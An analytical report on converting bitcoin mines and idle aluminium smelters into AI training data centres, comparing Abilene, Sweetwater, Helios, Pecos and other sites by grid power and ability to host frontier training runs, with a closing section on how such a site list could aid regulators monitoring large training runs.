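OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene is on land that Lancium, a Houston energy company, first offered to bitcoin miners. The campus had about 824 MW of IT power in November 2026. Lancium does not seem to have built a mine there. If it had, the campus would be the best example of a bitcoin mine converted to frontier AI.

Three other West Texas sites also have links to bitcoin mining. IREN, which began as a bitcoin miner, connected a 1.4 GW substation at its Sweetwater campus in May 2026. Galaxy, a digital assets company, is converting a former bitcoin mine called Helios, and Core Scientific is converting a site at Pecos that still mines bitcoin. Developers plan a gigawatt or more at each of the four sites, but only Abilene has enough working computers for a frontier training run.

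### What Lancium planned at Abilene

Lancium announced the campus in December 2021. It would start at 200 MW, grow to more than a gigawatt and host "Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive applications", according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021). Lancium and its customers expected to invest $2.4 billion over 20 years and create 57 full-time jobs.

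Lancium looked for places where wind and solar farms often produce more power than the lines can carry. A large customer there can buy cheap electricity, as long as it can cut back when the grid runs short. Lancium's software can raise or lower a customer's load in as little as five seconds. The company's president, Ali Fenn, told CNBC in a 2024 interview that the only suitable customers in 2018 were bitcoin miners. Lancium (2021) planned to start its first campus, at Fort Stockton, with a 325 MW bitcoin mine.

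Bitcoin miners may never have done more than express interest in the Abilene site. When Lancium (2022) broke ground there, it reported "initial interest from bitcoin miners and high performance computing services" but named no customer.

Mortenson, a construction company, began building a 200 MW substation for the campus in May 2022. A 300-foot span connected it to an existing transmission line. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development* describes bringing the substation from "de-energized" into service around the time of an expansion in the second half of 2024. If the substation had no power before then, it could not have supplied a large bitcoin mine.

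Local records also suggest that the Abilene site had no large bitcoin mine before the data centre. In June 2024 the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) called the project "in the early stages" and credited Lancium with spending on land and a substation. The following March, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) described Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre, as the first specialty developer on the site. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists Crusoe's first building as new construction. Baxtel's *Lancium* lists nothing at the site between a tax agreement in December 2021 and the start of that building in June 2024. A few containers of mining machines could be missing from all these records, but a 200 MW mine probably couldn't.

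### How much of the power came first

Lancium and Crusoe announced the AI project in July 2024 as a 200 MW data centre, the first phase of a 1.2 GW campus. Lancium already had the land and a 200 MW substation, but Mortenson only started building the second, 1 GW substation in spring 2025. About a sixth of the present grid connection therefore predates the change of use. Lancium had planned for a gigawatt since 2021, so it may also have held a place in the queue for the rest, but it is unclear when the grid operator approved the larger connection.

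The older substation alone could have supported 143 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4, or 167 MW at a PUE of 1.2. That range is around the lowest threshold and well below the minimum of about 217 MW for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained at the Stargate site in Texas.

Abilene is therefore a converted plan for a mine rather than a converted mine. The plan mainly contributed the location. Fenn told CNBC that conventional data centre developers wanted to be near cities, while miners needed only power and an internet connection, so Lancium had spent years looking for large amounts of electricity in remote places. Crusoe also came from the mining business and had helped miners use waste gas at oil fields. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the finished campus at $31.2 billion, 13 times what Lancium and its customers originally planned to spend over 20 years.

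The gigawatt substation was also built quickly. Mortenson energised the first transformer on 19 December 2025, nine months after construction began, and the whole substation on 10 March 2026. Three of the five main transformers were temporary units, because the permanent ones had not arrived. A developer that has approval and is willing to use temporary equipment can apparently build a gigawatt substation in about a year. The old substation at a closed smelter may therefore be worth less than the right to draw power through it.

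### From one building to eight

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) tracks the campus through satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. Crusoe began clearing land around the end of May 2024, and the first building was fully running 16 months later. Each of the eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that two were running in December 2025 and four in May 2026. In September, Oracle, which owns the chips, said it had delivered six, or 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the campus will reach the full 824 MW on 1 November, based on how long the earlier buildings took. Oracle had not given a date for the last two.

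The first two buildings would need about 250–290 MW including cooling, more than the older substation's rated 200 MW. But Epoch AI judges that the substation could power both after a 2024 expansion added a third transformer bay. Gas turbines next to the second building could also have supplied some of the power.

Crusoe disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Two buildings would hold 100,000, almost exactly the lower bound OpenAI gave for the Astra run. OpenAI used more than that, so it probably needed at least part of a third building. All eight would hold 400,000, the number Nvidia's chief executive said OpenAI planned to bring online.

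OpenAI had planned to expand at Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW of facility power but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects 672 MW of IT power there in the last quarter of 2027. Together, the two developments would then have about 1,500 MW, enough to power the estimated leading training run of 2027, but neither company would have a gigawatt to itself.

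### What on-site gas adds

A campus with its own generators can use more power than its grid connection delivers. The most it can run continuously is roughly:

Facility power = firm grid supply + on-site generation − generators held in reserve

Generators break down and need maintenance, so a developer can't count on all of them at once. If they are only for backup, they don't increase the load the site can normally support.

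The plant beside OpenAI's buildings at Abilene seems to have served both purposes. Lockwood's notes on Stargate list a January 2025 application for a 360.5 MW gas plant meant as backup. Epoch AI counted five turbines in place in September 2025 and five more under construction. In April 2026, it said the campus ran on a mix of gas and grid power and that four of its eight buildings had yet to open.

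At full size, OpenAI's part of the campus needs about 1,150 MW at a PUE of 1.4. The two substations can deliver 1,200 MW, so OpenAI's part no longer depends on the turbines. The turbines could still carry almost a third of the load if the grid ran short of power, which would give ERCOT some of the flexibility that Lancium promised when it planned to host miners.

Microsoft's buildings will rely on gas much more. Hoodline's *Microsoft Muscles Into Abilene AI Mega Campus After OpenAI Walks Away* (2026) reports that Crusoe told AP the buildings' gas plant could generate about 900 MW. That equals all of the site's facility power, so unless the grid provides backup, Microsoft will have to run below full capacity whenever a generator is down.

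OpenAI's next Texas campus, in neighbouring Shackelford County, shows how much reserve capacity a site without that backup might need. Epoch AI estimates that the campus will need about 2 GW to provide 1.4 GW of IT power. In November 2026 Texas permitted a 2,582 MW plant there with 620 gas engines (Thomas, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, 2026). About 480 of the engines could supply 2 GW, leaving about 140 in reserve. The developer's first permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needed.

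A gas plant lets a developer avoid the queue for a grid connection, but it needs an air permit. For two months before that permit, Texas had stopped approving gas plants for data centres. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, said during her campaign that she would pause all data centre permits until the state had new safeguards. A developer whose plan depends on gas could therefore lose more time than one that already has a grid connection.

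### Energised, approved and planned

Developers use the words "energised", "approved" and "planned" for power that a site doesn't yet consume, and the site may not have any computers. "Energised" means the substation is live. "Approved" means the grid operator has studied the load and agreed to serve it, possibly from a later date and with conditions. "Planned" capacity may be only a request.

ERCOT is reviewing large requests for capacity together in a 2026 study called Batch Zero, which divides them into two groups. Base Load keeps its requested capacity without further allocation, while Studied Load has to compete for the transmission capacity that remains. In September ERCOT told developers which group each project was in, but the classifications remain conditional.

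IREN's Sweetwater campus has an energised grid connection, but little has been built to use it yet. The campus has two parts, Sweetwater 1 (1,400 MW) and Sweetwater 2 (600 MW). On 1 May 2026 IREN (2026) announced that it had connected Sweetwater 1's substation to the ERCOT grid and expected to draw power gradually as it built and commissioned the data centres. ERCOT later classified both parts as conditional Base Load, according to w.media's *IREN granted conditional Base Load status for 2 GW Texas campus* (2026).

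IREN is unlikely to have run a large bitcoin mine at Sweetwater, since the site's high-voltage substation was not live until May 2026. It is unclear who will use the campus or when the first computers will start. IREN rents out AI computing as well as data centre space, so it could fill part of the site with its own chips before it signs a conventional lease.

IREN is moving out of mining. In the quarter to September 2026, AI brought in $200 million of its $228 million revenue, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. But the growth in AI revenue came mainly from Horizon 1, a data centre at another IREN campus.

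If Sweetwater 1 can use all 1,400 MW, it could support 1,000–1,167 MW of IT power at the two standard PUEs. That would meet the highest threshold, but with no margin at a PUE of 1.4.

### Helios: how 800 MW becomes 526 MW

Galaxy bought Helios from the mining company Argo Blockchain in December 2022 for about $65 million, according to Blockspace's *ERCOT approves 830 MW expansion at Galaxy’s Helios site*. Unlike Abilene, Helios was a working mine, and Galaxy has converted it in stages. The mine's peak power use is unclear.

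CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, has leased 526 MW of IT power at Helios for 15 years. The Energy Mag's *Galaxy’s Texas Expansion Faces Hurdle After Missing Base Load Status* gives the gross power behind the leases as 800 MW, so each megawatt of IT power takes 1.52 MW from the grid. Blockspace mistakenly describes the 800 MW as IT power.

The same ratio is 1.20 at Hawesville. If Galaxy could match it, 800 MW would support 667 MW of IT power, 141 MW more than CoreWeave has leased. The leases should bring Galaxy more than $1 billion a year, or at least $1.9 million per megawatt of IT power. At that rate, the extra 141 MW would be worth about $270 million a year, so Galaxy has a strong reason to lease it if the site can support it.

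The table compares the ratio at several sites. For the Shackelford County campus, the gross figure is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Site | Gross power (MW) | IT power (MW) | Gross ÷ IT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corsicana | 1,000 | 910 | 1.10 |
| Hawesville | 482 | 401 | 1.20 |
| Microsoft's buildings at Abilene | 900 | 672 | 1.34 |
| OpenAI, Shackelford County | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1.43 |
| OpenAI, Abilene | 1,200 | 824 | 1.46 |
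| Pecos, as planned | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1.50 |
| Helios | 800 | 526 | 1.52 |

Climate explains some of the difference. Epoch AI's estimate for Shackelford County allows for hot Texas summers and dry cooling. But Hawesville will also use dry cooling, and Kentucky's milder summers probably don't explain the whole difference. Galaxy may be holding back some capacity for equipment failures, or it may have promised only what it can deliver on the hottest day. TeraWulf, by contrast, has leased almost everything it could at Hawesville. Even at Helios's ratio, Hawesville would have 317 MW of IT power, just enough to pass the middle threshold.

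Corsicana's ratio looks optimistic compared with the other Texas sites' ratios. For Texas sites with no signed lease, a PUE of 1.4 is a safer assumption than 1.2.

### How Galaxy's gigawatts shrink

In January 2026 Galaxy announced that ERCOT had approved another 830 MW at Helios, which doubled the approved total to more than 1.6 GW. Galaxy also described this capacity as contracted with the utility. Blockspace called it "approved and connected", but Galaxy does not expect power for the new 830 MW until 2028.

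In September ERCOT classified both the original 800 MW and the additional 830 MW as conditional Base Load. It put three other Galaxy projects, with a combined 2,600 MW, into the Studied Load group. Galaxy had asked for Base Load status for one of them, the 700 MW Caspian project, but did not get it.

The table follows Galaxy's requests down to working capacity. The last column scales each amount to show what remains of every 1,000 MW requested.

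| Stage | MW | Per 1,000 MW requested |
|---|---:|---:|
| All five projects | 4,230 | 1,000 |
| Conditional Base Load | 1,630 | 385 |
| Leased, gross power | 800 | 189 |
| Leased, IT power | 526 | 124 |
| Delivered, IT power | 133 | 31 |

Some of this reduction is temporary, because the leased capacity will arrive in phases of 133, 260 and 133 MW. Converge Digest reports the first two phases, and Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* (2026) projects the second for the end of 2027 and the third for the end of 2028. The step from 800 MW to 526 MW is permanent, however, because cooling, losses and reserves will always take up some of the capacity. The Studied Load requests are the least certain, since ERCOT may allocate them less than Galaxy wants or nothing.

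Abilene has about six times as much working IT power as Helios, although Helios's developer has announced a far larger maximum capacity than Abilene's has.

### Pecos, where the mine is still running

Pecos has the best-documented bitcoin mine of the four sites. Core Scientific built it on open land in 2022 and finished a large expansion in October 2024, according to Baxtel's *Core Scientific*. In April 2026, Core Scientific (2026) reported 300 MW of gross power in use for mining. The company began building the site's first AI data hall that year.

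Core Scientific wants to expand its Pecos campus to about 1,500 MW of gross power and expects to lease out about 1,000 MW of that. It has contracted with the utility for another 300 MW, and the first AI capacity should be ready in early 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific to Expand Pecos Campus Capacity to 1.5 GW*. The company also plans to add generators, most likely gas-fired, on its own side of the utility's meter ("behind-the-meter" supply).

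The existing 300 MW and the new contract total 600 MW, or 400 MW of IT power at Core Scientific's ratio of 1.5. The other 900 MW of the plan would have to come from on-site generation or further grid contracts. Pecos has therefore secured enough power to reach the middle threshold, but it needs considerably more to reach the highest one. It is unclear who will use the AI capacity.

The existing mine's 300 MW would support about 200 MW of IT power, which is more than the lowest threshold, but Core Scientific would have to give up mining to use it all for AI. Building beside the mine lets the company keep some mining income while it waits for tenants, as Riot may do at Corsicana.

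### Thresholds met and thresholds promised

The table covers all four sites, but its figures for Abilene exclude Microsoft's buildings. All rows above "IT power leased" show gross power. A conditional approval is one that ERCOT could still change.

| | Abilene | Sweetwater | Helios | Pecos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak mining load (MW) | None known | None known | Unclear | At least 300 |
| Energised (MW) | 1,200 | 1,400 | At least 200 | 300 |
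| Approved or contracted (MW) | 1,200 | 2,000, conditional | 1,630, conditional | 600 |
| Requested or planned beyond that (MW) | None known | None known | 2,600 | 900 |
| IT power leased (MW) | 824 | Unclear | 526 | Unclear |
| Tenant | OpenAI | Unclear | CoreWeave | Unclear |
| Delivery | 2025–2026 | Unclear | 2026–2028 | From early 2027 |
| AI computing in late 2026 (MW of IT power) | 824 | None known | 133 | None known |
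| Highest threshold met in late 2026 | 300 MW | None | None | None |
| Highest threshold on paper | 300 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |

The 200 MW of energised capacity at Helios is the gross power needed for the first 133 MW of computing, at the site's ratio of gross power to computing power. The substation may be able to deliver more. The 2,600 MW of requests covers all three of Galaxy's Studied Load projects, including Caspian, which is outside the existing campus.

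Abilene passed the middle threshold around May 2026, when, by Epoch AI's estimate, its third and fourth buildings opened. It has 2.7 times the power estimated for a leading 2026 run, so it stays above the threshold even if Epoch AI's guess about the last two buildings is wrong. It cannot reach 1,000 MW unless OpenAI uses Microsoft's part of the campus or finds more power.

Helios is 17 MW short of the lowest threshold, though it already has more IT power than xAI probably used for Grok 3. Its newer chips have the computing power of about 160,000 H100s, compared with the 100,000 that trained Grok 3. The second phase of CoreWeave's lease will take Helios past 300 MW, probably at the end of 2027. To pass 1,000 MW, Galaxy would have to fill all 1,630 MW of its conditional Base Load, which would support about 1,070 MW of IT power at the present ratio.

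Sweetwater has more energised capacity than the other sites but no AI data centre known to be operating. At Helios's ratio of IT power to total power, Sweetwater's 1,400 MW substation would support only about 920 MW of IT power, so a gigawatt-scale run might also need the second site, which would bring the total to about 1,310 MW. At Abilene, 29 months passed between the first land clearing and the estimated opening of the eighth building. If IREN had started construction when it energised the Sweetwater substation and kept the same pace, it would have 824 MW of IT power in about October 2028.

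Pecos depends most on power its developer does not yet have. Once converted, its mine could support a run at the lowest threshold, and the power under its utility contracts could support one at the middle threshold. At the planned 1,500 MW, Pecos would have exactly 1,000 MW of IT power, so even a small shortfall in on-site generation would leave it with less power than the leading run of 2027 is estimated to need.

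## How many sites could host a leading run

Eight idled plants and bitcoin campuses appear to have enough power for 300 MW of IT equipment, the estimated size of a leading run in 2026. None has enough for 1,000 MW. AI companies have leased all or part of four of them. Two others still mine bitcoin and have no known AI tenant. The remaining two, Intalco and Mozal, are idle, but neither has a contract for the electricity.

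The count covers idled aluminium smelters, idled arc-furnace steel plants and bitcoin campuses above 100 MW, including sites where conversion has started. It leaves out closed power stations, although their grid connections can be just as useful, and plants whose owners are repairing war damage, such as Al Taweelah and Mobarakeh. A site passes a threshold if its grid connection could support that much IT power even at a PUE of 1.4. Where the connection is unknown, the site's old load is used. For Helios, Pecos and Abilene, the table instead uses the developer's own ratio or the IT power in the lease.

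### The known sites compared

| Site | Use before AI | Connection or old load (MW) | IT power (MW) | Power supply | Owner or tenant | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Hawesville | Smelter | 482 | 344–402 | Contracted | TeraWulf; Anthropic | 300 MW |
| Intalco | Smelter | 480–510 | 341–425 | No known contract | AltaGas (development rights) | 300 MW |
| Mozal | Smelter | 940 | 671–783 | No contract | South32 and partners | 300 MW |
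| Massena East | Smelter, then mine | 435 | 311–363 | Partly in use; permits paused | Alcoa; NYDIG | 300 MW, if all 435 MW is usable |
| Alcoa, Tennessee | Smelter | 218–530 | 156–443 | Dams not on offer | Alcoa | 150 MW, possibly 300 MW |
| New Madrid | Smelter | 322–343 after partial restart | 230–286 | Unclear | Magnitude 7 Metals | 150 MW |
| Lynemouth, Slovalco, Portovesme, Rheinwerk | Smelters | 220–300 each | 160–250 each | None known | Various | 150 MW |
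| Rotherham | Arc-furnace steel | 97 | 69–81 | Unclear | UK government plans to buy | None |
| Rockdale (Riot) | Mine | 700 | 500–583 | Live | AMD; unnamed AI lab | 300 MW |
| Rockdale (Bitdeer) | Mine | 563 | 402–469 | Live | Bitdeer | 300 MW |
| Corsicana | Mine | 1,000 | 714–833 | 400 MW live in March 2026 | Riot; unnamed AI lab | 300 MW |
| Helios | Mine | 800 | 526 | Conditionally approved; partly live | Galaxy; CoreWeave | 300 MW |
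| Pecos | Mine | 600 | 400 | Contracted; half live | Core Scientific | 300 MW |
| *Abilene* | *Planned for mining* | 1,200 | 824 | Live | Oracle; OpenAI | 300 MW |
| *Sweetwater* | *None known* | 1,400 | 1,000–1,167 | Live; conditionally approved | IREN | 1,000 MW |

The two sites in italics are included for comparison and aren't counted, because neither seems to have had a large mine. Several other sites, including Steelton, Wenatchee, Longview and Badin, are missing because nobody has published a usable load for them.

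Fifteen of the counted sites pass the 150 MW threshold. Eight clearly pass 300 MW, and Massena East and the Tennessee smelter might bring the total to ten.

The case for Massena East is now slightly stronger. 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, puts the most that the site's existing equipment can use at 435 MW and reports that NYDIG has applied for another 200 MW. Together these equal the 635 MW of the proposed campus, so NYDIG seems to regard the 435 MW as power it can keep, though that doesn't prove the utility would supply all of it around the clock.

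On 1 July 2026, the owner of the New Madrid smelter said it planned to restart about 75,000 tonnes of annual production before the end of the year, according to Canary Media's *US aluminum is poised for a comeback*. At 15–16 MWh per tonne, the restarted cells would draw 128–137 MW. That would leave 322–343 MW of the old load, or 230–286 MW of IT power, taking the site from just above the middle threshold to just below it.

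### Leased, mining or without power

The four leased sites are Hawesville, Corsicana, Helios and Riot's part of Rockdale. Most of the computers have yet to be installed. *A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure* (VanEck, 2026) estimated in June that mining companies had delivered only about 25% of the AI capacity they had leased out. VanEck, an investment firm that may own shares in these companies, expected that percentage to fall further before it rises, because the companies are leasing out capacity faster than builders can finish it. It also estimated the companies' near-term funding gap at about $50 billion.

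Bitdeer's half of Rockdale is the largest mining campus in the table without a known AI tenant. In a statement that VanEck quotes, Bitdeer expected to raise its capacity there to more than 740 MW and was talking to several possible tenants. At 740 MW the site would support 529–617 MW of IT power, more than Hawesville. At Pecos, a large cloud company's exclusive negotiating rights expired, and three others then opened talks about Pecos and another Core Scientific site.

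An AI developer could outbid a smelter for power at Intalco or Mozal. 凤凰网 cites an estimate by SAFE, an American energy policy group, that a new US smelter needs electricity at about $40 per MWh for decades to compete, while a data centre can operate normally at about $115. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alcoa's finance chief gave investors similar figures, with $30–40 for a smelter and data centres paying more than $100. Hawesville's implied price of $55 would have been too high for a competitive smelter but is about half what an AI developer can afford.

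A higher bid could bring power back to Intalco, where the wider grid can supply it, but drought would still limit the supply at Mozal.

### American smelters: 23 in 2000, four in 2025

S&P Global counts 25 active American smelters in 2000 and four in January 2026. *Aluminum*, Plunkert's chapter in the US Geological Survey's yearbook for 2000, reports that 12 companies operated 23 plants that year. The Survey collects data from the producers. The other two smelters in S&P Global's count may have been idle all year. The industry was already shrinking in 2000, and rising energy costs in the Pacific Northwest led several smelters to cut capacity before the year ended.

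Four smelters were producing in both 2024 and 2025. *Aluminum*, the Survey's annual summary, lists two companies operating four smelters in 2024 (Merrill, 2025) and three companies operating six in 2025 (Merrill, 2026), but the six include Hawesville and New Madrid, neither of which was producing. Restarting New Madrid would bring the number of working smelters to five.

The country has not opened a new smelter since 1980, so the four that worked in 2025 must have been among the 23. The other 19 have all stopped. Their average size can be estimated as follows:

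1. The 23 plants made almost 3.7 million tonnes in 2000.
2. The four survivors can make about 0.8 million tonnes, which leaves 2.9 million tonnes for the other 19.
3. Six of those have known capacities: Hawesville, New Madrid, Intalco, Tennessee, Massena East and Rockdale. Together they come to about 1.5 million tonnes.
4. The remaining 13 therefore made about 1.4 million tonnes, or 109,000 tonnes each.

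At 15–16 MWh per tonne, those 13 plants would have drawn an average of about 190–200 MW each. A site needs 180–210 MW to support 150 MW of IT power, the lowest threshold, so perhaps half of the plants drew enough to meet it. Only a few could have been large enough to meet the middle threshold, which requires an output of at least 200,000 tonnes a year.

An industry figure that would suggest far more is too high for any American smelter with a known capacity. Matt Meenan of the Aluminum Association, a trade group, told S&P Global that a single smelter needs about 11 TWh a year. That is an average of 1,256 MW, enough for 900–1,050 MW of IT power. A smelter would need a capacity of more than 700,000 tonnes to use that much, and the American plants with known capacities were all below 300,000.

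### Idle capacity in the rest of the world

Nobody seems to publish a list of the world's idle smelters with their grid connections, but Merrill's 2026 summary gives an upper limit on idle capacity. World smelting capacity was 79.7 million tonnes of aluminium a year at the end of 2025, and production that year was about 74 million tonnes. The United States had 0.65 million of the 5.7 million tonnes of unused capacity. The other 5.05 million tonnes would draw about 8,200 MW at Mozal's 14.2 MWh per tonne.

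If all of that unused capacity belonged to smelters of exactly the right size, it could make up 19–23 sites with 300 MW of IT power, or 39–45 sites with 150 MW. The true numbers must be lower, because some of the unused capacity is in smelters that are still partly running. For example, output in Norway, Iceland, Russia and Australia was 85–96% of capacity. About four million tonnes of the unused capacity is in countries that Merrill groups together as "other", so the number of whole plants it represents can't be worked out from these figures. Half the maximum, or about ten sites at 300 MW or 20 at 150 MW, seems a generous estimate.

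The figures also predate Mozal's closure and presumably exclude permanently closed plants, such as Lynemouth. Counting these plants would raise the total, but probably by only a few sites.

### How many bitcoin mines are large enough

The last federal count of American cryptocurrency mines is nearly three years old. The Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 mines and estimated the combined maximum demand of 101 of them at 10,275 MW, an average of about 102 MW each.

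An average alone doesn't show how many mines are large. One simple assumption is that their sizes follow an exponential distribution, with many small mines and progressively fewer large ones:

Number of mines above a given size = 101 × e^(−size ÷ 102 MW)

This formula predicts that the largest of 101 mines would draw about 530 MW. The largest mines the EIA mentions are the two at Rockdale, at up to 500 MW each, so the assumption is at least plausible. The formula implies that about 38 mines were above 100 MW in early 2024. Between 13 and 17 had the 180–210 MW needed for the lowest threshold, and two or three had the 360–420 MW needed for the middle one.

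The EIA planned to replace its estimate with a mandatory monthly survey but discontinued the survey. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still used the 2024 data to show Congress where the mines were.

In September 2025, the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated about 6.3 GW at large operating sites and another 2.5 GW under construction, according to CARNM, a New Mexico association of commercial property brokers. The 6.3 GW is well below the EIA's total, presumably because it excludes smaller mines. The combined 8.8 GW could supply 21–24 campuses with 300 MW of IT power, or 42–49 with 150 MW, if every site were exactly the right size. Real sites vary in size, so half of those numbers is again a reasonable upper estimate.

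No newer source seems to count the sites. CARNM says there is no exact count of mines suitable for conversion, and VanEck tracks companies and leases. All 12 companies on VanEck's June 2026 list were discussing or negotiating AI deals, so a future survey may find few large campuses that only mine bitcoin.

Bitcoin mines abroad probably add a few candidates. In a 2024 industry survey that the Congressional Research Service cites, the United States accounted for about 75% of respondents' reported mining power, followed by Canada with 7% and Paraguay with 3%.

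### A range for each threshold

The table combines these estimates. The lower figures cover known sites or come from the more cautious calculation, and the higher ones allow for unidentified sites. Massena East is listed only as a smelter and Rockdale only as bitcoin mines, to avoid counting either property twice.

| Kind of site | 150 MW | 300 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| American smelters closed or idled since 2000 | 9–14 | 2–8 | 0 |
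| Idle smelters abroad | 5–20 | 1–10 | 0 |
| Idled arc-furnace plants | 0–3 | 0–1 | 0 |
| American bitcoin campuses | 13–24 | 5–12 | 0 |
| Total | 27–61 | 8–31 | 0 |

The row for steel plants is mostly a judgement, since few arc-furnace plants of any kind have a large enough connection. For smelters, the table shows how much power the sites once used. Owners demolished some of these plants more than a decade ago, and utilities have had time to promise the capacity to other customers. The number of sites that could get the power is probably near the bottom of each range.

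The zeros in the last column could change if Galaxy uses all its conditional approvals at Helios or Core Scientific completes its plan for Pecos. Both expansions depend mainly on new power, so they provide little evidence of what an old connection is worth.

### The bar moves faster than the builders

Fixed thresholds make these sites look better than they are, because the leading run keeps growing while developers build. Suppose that the largest run needed 150 MW of facility power in mid-2025, and that the requirement grows at the historical 2.2 times a year. The time until it exceeds a site's power is:

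Years = ln(site's facility power ÷ 150 MW) ÷ ln(2.2)

The calculation gives 1.48 years (December 2026) for Hawesville's 482 MW and 2.33 years (October 2027) for Mozal's 940 MW. Nearly doubling the power adds only about ten months. The table shows results for other sites and for growth of 2.9 times a year, the top of EPRI's range.

| Site | Facility power (MW) | Overtaken at 2.2 times a year | Overtaken at 2.9 times a year | Conversion complete |
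|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Hawesville | 482 | December 2026 | August 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Helios | 800 | August 2027 | January 2027 | End of 2028 |
| Mozal | 940 | October 2027 | March 2027 | End of 2028 at the earliest |
| Corsicana | 1,000 | November 2027 | April 2027 | July 2028 or later |
| Sweetwater | 1,400 | April 2028 | August 2027 | October 2028 or later |

In every case, the leading run outgrows the site before construction finishes. At the slower growth rate, it outgrows Corsicana about eight months before completion and Hawesville more than a year before. The dates for Mozal and Sweetwater are hypothetical, since no developer has agreed to convert Mozal and Sweetwater's completion date is unclear. The July 2028 date for Corsicana is only when the tenant gets the last of the powered land.

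GPT-6 Astra is known to have used at least 100,000 GPUs, which implies 260–304 MW of facility power and provides a check on the formula's starting point. If OpenAI trained Astra around the middle of 2026 and no other developer did a larger run, the requirement was a little below the 330 MW that the formula gives for that date. Starting from Astra would move Hawesville's date from December 2026 to between late January and April 2027, but the campus would still be about a year too late.

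The power needed for a leading run could also grow more slowly. Hawesville would be big enough for one when it opens if growth since mid-2025 averaged no more than about 1.5 times a year. For Corsicana, growth would have to slow only slightly, to 1.9 times a year. A modest slowdown would therefore make the gigawatt sites big enough, but not those the size of a typical American smelter.

A developer who bought a site in December 2026 and converted it in two years would need about 2,370 MW of facility power to host a leading run on the day it opened. Starting the calculation from EPRI's lower trend line instead of Grok 3's actual cluster still gives a requirement of nearly 1,900 MW. Every site in the comparison table has far less power than either figure.

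Some steps are hard to speed up. Once a building has a roof, Epoch AI assumes it takes another 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is late, the work takes longer. The requirement, which grows 2.2 times a year, rises by 38% in those 150 days.

### Splitting one run among several sites

A training run may be able to span several sites, although the analysis so far assumes it has to fit on one. In its study of decentralised training, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical run that spreads 10 GW of facility power across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site has 300–800 MW of spare power, about the same as the larger smelters and bitcoin mines.

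In data parallelism, every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes a different share of each batch of training data. Each site uses its share to calculate a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's parameters. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients and make the same corrections to every copy before starting the next batch.

Spreading a training run across distant sites would slow it only slightly. In Epoch AI's scenario, a 4,800 km loop of optical fibre links the sites, and light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel round it. Sending the gradients for a hypothetical model of 72 trillion parameters takes another 190 milliseconds, even at 6 petabits a second, which is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The two delays total about a fifth of a second per batch. The chips need almost five seconds to process a batch, so the exchanges would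 lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most.

The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres. This estimate leaves out most of the practical difficulties, such as getting permission to lay cable across many states.

A leading run split among distant campuses would be much larger than existing experiments, though nothing in Epoch AI's calculation suggests that it would fail. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centre buildings, probably close together. In May 2025 Nvidia tested the method with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart.

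Two sites in the table could already form such a pair. Corsicana and Rockdale are about 160 km apart, and the same lab has reportedly leased space at both. The two leases total 1,101 MW of IT power, enough to pass the highest threshold, which neither site passes alone. If the lab is Anthropic, it could also use Hawesville, roughly 1,100 km from Corsicana. There is no public sign that Anthropic plans to do this.

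The eight sites that pass the 300 MW threshold would together have 3,900–4,400 MW of IT power if all were in use. That is well above the 1–2 GW of facility power that EPRI forecasts for a leading run in 2028, but the sites' owners and tenants would have to agree to share.

Developers have good reasons to try bigger campuses first. A long network adds places where a run can fail and makes saving and restarting the model more complicated. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that may need far more communication between chips. Epoch AI expects companies to secure as much power as they can at single sites and to spread a run across several only when they must. It thinks they will prefer several locations once runs exceed 10 GW.

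Utilities may push AI developers to split runs across several sites sooner than they otherwise would. Epoch AI notes that requests for new grid connections above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process, and that utilities are reluctant to build for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt. Several medium-sized connections in different regions are easier to get. If runs are split this way, an existing 482 MW connection can still host part of a run long after it has become too small to host a whole one.

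But distributed training would give smelters and bitcoin mines much more competition. Epoch AI found its 23 sites by looking for gas power stations that are often idle. The largest, in Maryland, has nearly 800 MW to spare and produces only 2% of what it could in a year. A developer who can use such sites has less reason to pay a high price for an old smelter.

### What a short list is worth to a monitor

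A regulator or treaty body that wanted to know about every leading run could start with a list like this one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues raises the possibility of visiting every aluminium smelter. Of the sites counted here, only 8–31 might support 300 MW of IT power, and 27–61 might support 150 MW. Even the larger group is small enough to photograph by satellite every month.

The list is most useful for finding projects that monitors would miss if they watched only the grid connection queues. A developer who needs a new connection above 200 MW has to apply years in advance, and grid operators often publish these requests, but one who takes over an old smelter or a bitcoin mine may not need to apply at all.

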